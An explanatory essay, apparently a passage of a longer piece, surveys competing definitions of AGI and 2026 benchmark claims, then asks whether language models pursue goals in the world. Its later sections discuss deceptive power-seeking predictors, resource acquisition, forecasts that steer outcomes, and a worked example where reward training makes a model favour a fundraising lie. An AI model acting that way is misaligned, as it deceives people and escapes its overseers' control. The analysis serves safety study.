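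The phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, began as a contrast with narrow programs. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, traces it to a little-noticed 1997 article on military technology by the physicist Mark Gubrud. A few years later, some researchers wanted a title for a book about machines with abilities as broad as people's. "Artificial intelligence" no longer seemed suitable, because people used it for chess programs and spam filters. Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's article.

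The "general" in "AGI" originally referred to how many things a machine could do, not how well it did them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, still uses it that way. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, he said, were barely articulate but general, because a user could ask them for an open-ended range of things. By this definition, the imagined program would easily qualify as general intelligence. But Agüera y Arcas also notes that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness.

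### Achieving goals in many environments

In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published the best-known formal definition. They boiled some seventy earlier definitions down to one sentence, which Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." As a formula, the intelligence of an agent π is

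Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

If there are only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits, their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the two simpler environments and 0 in the most complex one scores 0.141. An agent that earns 0.5 in the two simpler ones and a perfect 1 in the most complex one scores 0.079.

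A person to talk to also counts as an environment, but a program that simulates a person would be enormously long. If it took a million bits, conversation would have a weight of 2^−1,000,000, so human-level conversation adds practically nothing to the sum directly. The imagined program would get a high score only if its abilities carried over to a huge number of much simpler environments, such as one where it has to find out which of two buttons gives a reward more often.

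The formula also sets no threshold for intelligence, so it can rank systems but not classify them as intelligent or unintelligent. No one can calculate the ranking exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter concluded that this makes the measure entirely subjective unless someone can justify a particular choice of language.

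Dhar and colleagues would drop the word "intelligence" and measure only generality, which they define as a system's average performance across a range of tasks. The result depends largely on which tasks are chosen, since a program with human-level language processing would score well on things people do with text but badly if the tasks included driving and cooking.

A plain average can also give the same score to a system that fails only at the hardest tasks and one that fails unpredictably at easy ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore propose a further measure, which rates a system as more general when its successes are spread over a narrower range of difficulty. As printed, however, this measure penalises ability. If a system solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond, doubling that difficulty divides its generality score by 2.8. The measure is therefore only sensible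 for comparing systems of equal overall ability.

### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (November 2019) instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet argued that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player but cannot learn draughts. Roughly, a system counts as more intelligent if it can learn tasks that differ more from what it has met before, with less built-in knowledge and practice.

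By this definition, the imagined program's excellent summaries are not evidence of intelligence, because the program may have needed trillions of tokens to learn to write them. An examiner would have to give it an unfamiliar task and see how quickly it learned.

Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI for this purpose. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces these puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by exploring, and then plan a way to win. Players are scored on success and efficiency, so they lose marks for taking many moves.

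ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person, and measures systems against that definition. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it tested about 500 members of the public. Its human standard for each level is the median number of moves among the players who finished.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in spring 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The table gives Astra's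 scores at several settings for how much it reasons before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more to Astra's score than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with its memory and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

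OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in that harness, which The Decoder attributes to the model losing its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported much better results with memory switched on. Many news reports then compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixed the effects of a better model and a better harness. In the official harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for one generation of models.

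The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, since all of them work under the same conditions. For comparing a system with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, because human players remember their thinking from one move to the next. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra's notes show that it invented a compact shorthand for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and planned its moves in it, which may explain its efficiency.

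By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. On the same list, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% on the original grid puzzles and 81.7% on their harder successors, but 2.55% on the games. Its puzzle scores alone would have badly overstated how well it learns in general, so no single version of the test should be given too much weight.

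ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world often lacks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted by Information Age, says that the test covers only the ability to adapt to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general. Developers can also train their models extensively on similar games, and Chollet wanted to rule out skill gained this way. Keeping the test games private stops a model from memorising them but doesn't prevent this kind of practice.

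### Levels and domains

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided a single threshold in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system's performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills:

- Level 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Level 2, Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
- Level 3, Expert: better than 90% of skilled adults
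- Level 4, Virtuoso: better than 99% of them
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than everyone

A system is assigned a level only if it reaches that level on most of the tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at Level 1, although it already did some things, such as writing short essays, at Level 2. The imagined program would be at Level 1 for much the same reason, since it matches ordinary adults at three tasks but may or may not do well at the rest. The strongest systems of 2026 are at least at Level 1 and plausibly at Level 2, given their results in programming and mathematics, but Morris and colleagues did not supply the set of tasks needed to settle which. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, so a system that only answers questions could in principle reach any level.

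Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on the MMLU exam, and a large group of co-authors proposed a set of tasks for measuring general intelligence in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The paper defines an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's thinking. Its tasks follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups and underlies nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals. The tasks cover ten domains, each worth ten points.

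| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The imagined program scores zero for seeing and hearing. It also scores zero for storing memories, because its parameters are fixed and it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It can therefore score no more than 70%, however well it uses language. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, despite full marks for reading and writing.

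The total depends on giving every domain the same weight, and there is no strong reason why hearing should count for as much as reasoning. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* that people once considered a large store of facts a hallmark of intelligence and now care more about solving new problems. The list of domains could also have been different. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Legg co-wrote, also lists ten faculties, but they include attention and social cognition (Fortune, 2026), neither of which is a separate domain in the table above. Changing the weights would not alter the verdict on GPT-5, because a system that scores zero in a domain falls short of a well-educated adult whenever that domain has any weight.

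### Paid work and a forecasting question

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates this into two requirements. The system must be able to do many kinds of work, and it must do them without a person directing each step. The imagined program does not meet the second requirement, because it only replies to messages. If "most economically valuable work" includes nursing and building, no system without a body meets the definition either.

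For office work, the question is open. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a process with several steps. These are percentages of the available marks, and OpenAI did not give human results alongside them, so they don't show whether Astra does better than people. GDPval, OpenAI's own test, compares a model's work with that of professionals, but the news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra. When GPT-6.2 came out in November, OpenAI said that its Astra version scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a new version of GDPval, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That figure measures improvement over an older model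 and doesn't show how either model compares with people.

The forecasting site Metaculus has the most concrete definition, because its users need to know when a question has been answered. For what it calls weakly general AI, a single system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that no longer takes place;
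- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schemas;
- do better than three-quarters of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the picture on the screen, after less than 100 hours of play.

The imagined program might manage the conversation and the schemas, but it cannot see an exam page or a game. On 26 July 2026 the forecasters' median date for a system that does all four was 23 August 2028. Systems can win medals in mathematics, but the date also partly reflects whether forecasters expect anyone to meet the detailed conditions. Someone has to arrange the tests, and a general-purpose system whose training text includes most of the web has almost certainly been trained on more than ten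 SAT exams.

### The *Nature* comment and the reply

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that general intelligence had already arrived (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). (The linguist, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who ran the San Diego Turing tests.) They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do.

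Chen and colleagues reject requirements they consider unfair. They argue that a machine need not be perfect, master every field or make revolutionary discoveries on demand, because no person can. Nor does it have to work like a brain. They sort the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson describes for the university. The lowest is conversation and basic literacy, the middle is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is scientific revolutions. Chen and colleagues hold that current models meet the lower two levels, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

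They also deny that intelligence requires autonomy. In a passage quoted by a reader on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous (*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), they compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when asked. Such an oracle would be intelligent without ever acting on its own initiative. The imagined text-only program resembles this oracle, so by their reasoning it probably qualifies as general intelligence, provided it can handle practical and creative problems as well as conversation.

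Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the opposing case in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their short reply in *Nature*. They argue that the term always meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it to mean good scores on tests. They also argue that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. For example, in a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly.

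Their historical argument has a weak point. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard, but that definition is purely behavioural, because its formula depends only on the rewards an agent earns. A pigeon that earned high rewards in every environment would be extremely intelligent by that measure, whatever went on in its head. So someone who adopts Legg and Hutter's standard can require a machine to handle a much wider range of situations than any benchmark covers, but not to think in the right way.

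Their evidence about reliability is stronger. In a study of how people and models rate news sources, the models mostly reached the same final ratings as people. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people often withheld judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings. Models showed the same weakness in the tests of question answering, and it matters under any of the definitions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That figure is less useful here because it depends on how fast companies adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

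### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the press conference that people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model". When a journalist asked whether this was an official announcement, Brockman answered, according to 虎嗅网, that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or a spiritual idea. The agreement used to have a clause that AGI would trigger, but the companies have replaced it with fixed dates. Brockman was more direct in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

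Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply in *Nature*, objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus was right, and Nvidia also profits from the belief that its chips can produce AGI.

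Forrester, a consultancy, says in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Marcus's own standard has changed too. It notes that Marcus helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, but answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks several of these tasks would take superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage had said that completing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. The bet is older than Astra, so Marcus did not invent the tasks to exclude it. But the two standards are not interchangeable, because a system could match a well-educated adult, as *A Definition of AGI* requires, and still fail most of the tasks.

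AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) tries to supply what Brockman and Huang left out by comparing Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include the Coffee Test (a robot must make coffee in a house it has never seen), the Robot Student Test (it must earn a university degree) and the Employment Test (it must do the jobs that people do for pay). The society found evidence of Astra's ability on several dimensions of intelligence, but no direct tests of it on others. For Turing's imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models.

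The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a possible solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to check it. A company may have one model that proves theorems, another that controls a robot and a third that passes for human in conversation, but no single system that does all three.

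### The verdicts

| Definition | Imagined text-only program | Strongest systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: an open-ended range of tasks, at any level | yes | yes |
| Legg and Hutter: rewards across all environments | no pass mark; conversation barely counts | no pass mark; nobody can calculate the score |
| Chollet and ARC Prize: learning any skill as efficiently as people | unknown without a test of learning | at human level in small games; unproven for most skills |
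| Morris and colleagues: levels | Level 1 | at least Level 1, plausibly Level 2 |
| *A Definition of AGI*: ten domains | no, at most 70% | unproven; GPT-5 had 57% in 2025 |
| OpenAI's charter: most valuable work, autonomously | no | unproven for office work; no if physical work counts |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | no, two of the tests need images | not by July 2026, judging by the forecasts |
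| Chen and colleagues: almost all cognitive tasks | probably yes | yes |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues: robust competence in new situations | not on the strength of its language alone | no, in their view in early 2026 |

Barnett's second claim is true under Chen and colleagues' definition or Agüera y Arcas's, and true in a weak sense if Level 1 is enough. Under most of the other definitions, human-level language processing would not by itself be general intelligence.

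### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Some of these disputes, including the one about autonomy, would remain even if everyone knew exactly what the systems could do. Chen and colleagues accept that language models do not form goals of their own, and that even a coding agent normally starts work only when a user gives it a task. Will Conner, one of their critics on Daily Nous, agrees, but he thinks a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations, and they think it need not. Legg and Hutter's definition falls between these views, since their agent has to pursue rewards but the environment sets them. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar, since Astra had to work out the aim of each game but did not decide for itself to play.

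The dispute over learning is partly of this kind. Critics say that a child learns a word from a few examples while a model needs a vast amount of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays no worse than one who took a year. This is a fair answer if intelligence means someone's current skill, but not if it means the ability to learn the next game, as Chollet meant. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do despite having read far less.

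There is also the factual question of whether current systems can build up skills after training, as an employee does over months in a job. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that they can learn quickly within one game. But 虎嗅网 points out that Astra discarded the notation it had invented once the notation was no longer needed, so it did not improve from one task to the next. A direct test would be to give a system and some new hires the same unfamiliar work for six months and compare their progress.

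Hardly anyone disputes the facts about perception and the body. The imagined program cannot see, GPT-5 saw rather badly, and none of the language models discussed here can make coffee without a robot. Chen and colleagues say that intelligence does not require a body, because people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and because Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. They call the opposite view an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, replies that their own definition is anthropocentric, since it refers to the tasks that a person can do, and some of those involve moving and handling things. Chen and colleagues could answer that these are not cognitive tasks, but their argument would then depend on what counts as cognitive, and a surgeon or a carpenter might disagree with a philosopher about that.

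Reliability is mostly a question of fact that researchers can measure. IBTimes UK reports that the Astra version of GPT-6.2 was tested on questions that analysts might have to answer from real spreadsheets and reports, and got 62.5% of them right on all five attempts. If the attempts are independent, its average score on a single attempt is between 62.5% and 91%. The lower figure applies if it always gets the same questions right and always fails the others, and the higher one if it is equally likely to fail any question. In the first case, a user could trust it with the questions it is known to handle, but in the second, any answer might be wrong.

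How reliable a system must be before we say it "can do" a task is also a matter of definition. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra can complete 12-hour tasks by itself if the required success rate is 50%, but only 70-minute tasks if it is 80%. Human analysts make mistakes in spreadsheets too, and giving them the same five attempts would at least show whether Astra is less reliable than they are.

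## Whether a text predictor would pursue goals in the world

Barnett expected that human-level language software would not be very dangerous, whether or not it counted as a general intelligence, because it would lack the capacity for world-optimisation.

### A test for world-optimisation

A system optimises the world if it chooses its outputs because of what it predicts they will cause. Having a large effect is not enough. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe, but it isn't there for that purpose.

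The rock example comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A wider pipe would make no difference to the rock, but a profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

This definition gives a test, which Kenton and colleagues illustrate with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

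0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slides the opposite way three-quarters of the time. Going left now gives the 70% chance. If the mouse learns about the ice and starts going left, it was going right to get the cheese. If it keeps going right, it may only have had a habit.

Whether something counts as an agent can depend on what one includes in the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. Training would have produced different behaviour if the program's actions had different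 effects, but once its parameters are fixed, the program generally doesn't adapt. It can still behave in a goal-directed way, so a safety assessment has to consider how training shaped it as well as what it does now.

### The argument from training

The case that a language model fails this test has three premises:

1. Training scores the model only on how well its probabilities match text that already exists.
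2. The model's only options are next tokens.
3. No part of the score depends on what an output causes.

The first and third premises follow from the loss, which depends only on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens somebody wrote. During this training, nobody reads the model's predictions or acts on them. Each prediction starts from the real text, whatever the model predicted earlier, so the model can't lower its loss by steering the passage towards something easier to predict. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call a predictor myopic if it makes each prediction as good as possible and never uses early outputs to make later predictions easier.

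The second premise came up in *Two small experiments on GPT-2*, a 2019 thread on LessWrong. One commenter compared language models with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue searches many moves ahead, but only through chess moves, so the commenter thought it would not take over the world even with infinite computing power. A language model's options are likewise limited to which word comes next.

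Another commenter argued that a program able to answer complicated technical questions must be able to use resources to further its goal of answering them. Someone replied that, by the same reasoning, a calculator that multiplies two 100-digit numbers must be using resources to further its goal of doing arithmetic.

The dispute mattered because the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and protect itself, since both help with most goals. The commenter who cited Deep Blue answered that his argument applies only to systems that choose actions for their consequences. If a text predictor is not such a system, there is no reason to expect it to seize more computers to improve its predictions.

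The two comparisons show that a program can be highly skilled, and can even plan, without pursuing anything outside its task. They are less convincing about language. Unlike a chess move, a sentence can have meaning outside the task, for example as an order to a supplier or as code that someone runs. A program that could answer any technical question would also presumably need a model of the world, which a calculator lacks. The Deep Blue commenter accepted this possibility but replied that, for the program to pursue goals in the world, the model would also have to be connected to the choice of output in the right way, so that, for example, the program favoured words that would lead someone to upgrade its hardware.

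Training on text doesn't reward such a connection, but that doesn't prove it is absent. Hubinger and colleagues say that a powerful language model might be a loose collection of heuristics, a model of the world that produces predictions, an agent that tries to minimise its prediction error, or a deceptive agent that is trying to gain power. Any of these might predict the training text well and then behave differently in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues think that developers have a better chance of getting a system that only predicts than of instilling most other aims, because prediction is a simple objective. They have not proved this, so the argument from training makes world-optimisation by a base model unlikely but does not rule it out.

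### Predicting people who plan

People with goals wrote much of the text that models learn from. To predict the next move in the record of a grandmaster's game, a model has to find strong moves. To continue the minutes of a strategy meeting, it has to work out what the strategists would propose. Predicting people who reason about consequences might require the model to reason similarly, even though training rewarded only the prediction. A commenter in the GPT-2 thread thought this was the best counterargument to the predictor view.

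*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives evidence that models at least infer what a writer believes and intends. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed another set, and the third believed both, including the contradictions. Each article listed ten statements by a single author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labels showing who wrote them.

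Most of the network's own articles were each consistent with a single author, with 31% matching the first type and 33% the second. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity halfway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of its output matched that type's beliefs. He concluded that the network could imitate an agent but was clearly not one as a whole, since it had no consistent beliefs across articles.

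Andreas also cites a 2017 experiment on real text, in which a network learned to predict 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of one unit indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, although the network had never received the star ratings. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. Both experiments show that a goal or belief inferred from the text can control what a predictor writes next. They don't show that the networks planned, because praising a product is a much simpler aim than carrying out a plan.

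In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus developed this idea into a general account of language models. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains that people thinking about AI safety had usually imagined agents, which pursue goals, genies, which carry out orders, or oracles, which answer questions. Janus argued that models like GPT-3 are instead simulators, which continue whatever situation the text describes. The characters in that situation may have goals that the simulator does not share. Janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern animals and rocks without having an animal's goals.

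The test for world-optimisation helps to distinguish a character from the model writing it. Suppose a base model is continuing a story about a thief who plans to enter a museum through the roof. If the user adds that the roof has an alarm, the thief's plan will probably change, so the thief passes the test, at least within the story. But if the next paragraph is from a detective's point of view, the same model will write a plan to catch the thief. The model as a whole does not keep working towards either outcome.

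The simulator view supports Barnett's claim that the model itself does not optimise the world, but it weakens his conclusion that the software would not be very dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues expect that pure predictors would never turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions, "unless they are predicting an agent that would do that". The risk then depends on which characters the text leads the model to simulate, and on whether anyone or anything carries out their plans.

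A commenter in the GPT-2 thread thought that calculating a dangerous plan was only a small step from somehow getting it implemented. Another replied that people have known for decades how to destroy civilisation with a nuclear winter, and nobody has done it. That is a fair reply about plans that need a government's weapons, but it is less reassuring about plans that one person with a computer could carry out.

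### Predictions that make themselves true

People who read a model's predictions may act on them and change what happens. In 2019 Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored this possibility in a parable about a forecasting machine called the Predict-O-Matic. A machine whose score improves whenever its predictions come true might learn to make them come true.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. They call a predictor stable if no other predictor would do better on the outcomes that result from using it. They call a predictor optimal if it has the lowest loss when each possible predictor is scored on the outcomes that would result from its own use.

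Suppose a trusted website publishes the chance that each small bank in a country will fail within a year. If a bank's forecast is below 50%, customers leave their money in and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If the forecast is 50% or more, they withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing.

| Published forecast | What customers do | Actual chance of failure | Average surprise |
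|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | leave their money in | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | withdraw it | 99% | 0.08 bits |

Forecasts of 10% and 99% are both accurate and stable, but the 99% forecast has a lower loss because a near-certain event is easier to predict. A system that chose forecasts for their effect on its own score would therefore publish 99% and ruin the banks, while a system fitted to records from calm years would publish 10%.

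Suppose the government guarantees all deposits, so that a gloomy forecast no longer causes withdrawals and every bank has a 10% chance of failing. A system that chose forecasts for their effects would switch to 10% once it learned of the guarantee. The system fitted to calm years would already be publishing 10% and would have no reason to change. In their review *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the first system's way of lowering the loss steering and the second's learning.

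Ordinary retraining tends to produce stable predictors rather than ones that steer outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves this for a broad class of methods that, in the long run, do about as well as the best single model would have done on the same data. These methods learn from the outcomes that occurred and do not consider what a different forecast would have caused. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) similarly replied to Demski that a predictor's model of the world might include a machine that makes accurate predictions, without the predictor recognizing that machine as itself.

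A stable predictor can still do damage. If the website's records began with a panic, retraining would settle on a forecast of 99%, and banks would keep failing even though no system was aiming for that outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where retraining leads to the worst possible predictor, as measured by its loss after its predictions have affected the outcomes. A record of accurate forecasts would not reveal the problem, since *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still produce forecasts that are practically indistinguishable from those outcomes.

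A base model's outputs cannot influence the fixed text it trains on. But developers train new models on the web, which now contains text from earlier models, so a phrase or a false claim could become more common because models keep repeating it. This feedback alone does not reward a model for influencing the world. However, if a company kept whichever version brought the most users back, it would be selecting models for their effects on people.

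### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that advanced AI could remain a tool. His example, in a 2012 argument excerpted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. A tool and an agent can both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, such as speed, but the tool shows its calculation to the user, while the agent carries out the action.

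This kind of tool differs from a text predictor because it compares actions by their consequences. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* calls it a planning oracle. It still need not optimise the world, as long as it doesn't choose what to display for its effect on the user. A discussion called *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* gives an example of a system without that safeguard. Asked to get rid of a disease, the system outputs a report so frightening that the patient kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost. A reply says that a tool would tend to choose its answer separately from how to present it.

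That separation does not keep people from following bad advice. Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that countless drivers follow Google Maps routes, so the program changes the traffic it describes. Routes that are best for each driver separately can make driving in an area worse for everyone. Gwern also expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. A language model's plan could likewise have large effects because many people follow it, even if the model did not choose it for those effects.

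Gwern's main argument is that people will replace tools with agents, partly because agents are faster. If a person's checks take up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. In chess contests between human-computer teams, human judgement was once a great advantage, but Gwern reports that by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

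Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect and how long to think can learn more from the same resources. An agent can always decide not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, though he notes that this depends on the agent having enough data to learn when acting is useless. Even if the agent performs better, a user might accept slightly worse results to keep control.

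*Tools want to become agents* adds that an AI tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself, since it is one of the user's most effective resources. More recently, *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, said that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. A commenter on Barnett's post said that a user could easily turn a language model into an agent by having it predict the user's next actions and letting a computer execute them.

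Despite the two titles, none of this requires a tool to want anything, because the pressure comes from users and companies. So the argument from training could be entirely correct about text predictors and still be little comfort, since people would not leave them as text predictors.

### One request, two systems

Suppose a small library asks for a plan to raise money, and only three plans are possible. In the table, the base model's probabilities reflect how often each plan follows such a request in its training text. All the figures are invented.

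A base model may not answer with the best plan it could produce. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation selections from the work* reports that GPT-3 sorted lists better when the prompt looked like the output of a Python program than when it asked for a sorted list. The library would similarly have to find an opening that is usually followed by a good fundraising plan.

Now suppose a company gives the model further training, using the money raised as the reward. The method is the one that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, with a reward *r* and a penalty of strength β for departing from the base model. The best balance between the two gives each plan the probability

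p_new = p_old × e^(r/β) / Z

where p_old is the base model's probability and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With *r* in thousands of dollars, the results are:

| Plan | Money raised | Base model | Rewarded, β = 5 | Rewarded, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a book sale | $3,000 | 60% | 29% | 2% |
| Write to past donors | $8,000 | 35% | 45% | 17% |
| Claim falsely that the library is closing | $15,000 | 5% | 26% | 81% |

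The base model sometimes proposes the lie because some people do. With a weak enough penalty, the rewarded system proposes it most of the time because the lie works. The degree of optimisation increases as β falls.

To apply the test, suppose newspapers start checking such claims, so the lie raises only $1,000. If the company repeats the training with β = 2, the probability of the lie falls from 81% to 0.4%, and that of writing to past donors rises to 87%. The base model, given the same prompt, still proposes the lie 5% of the time. Its plans now raise $4,650 on average, down from $5,350, and nothing in its training corrects for the loss.

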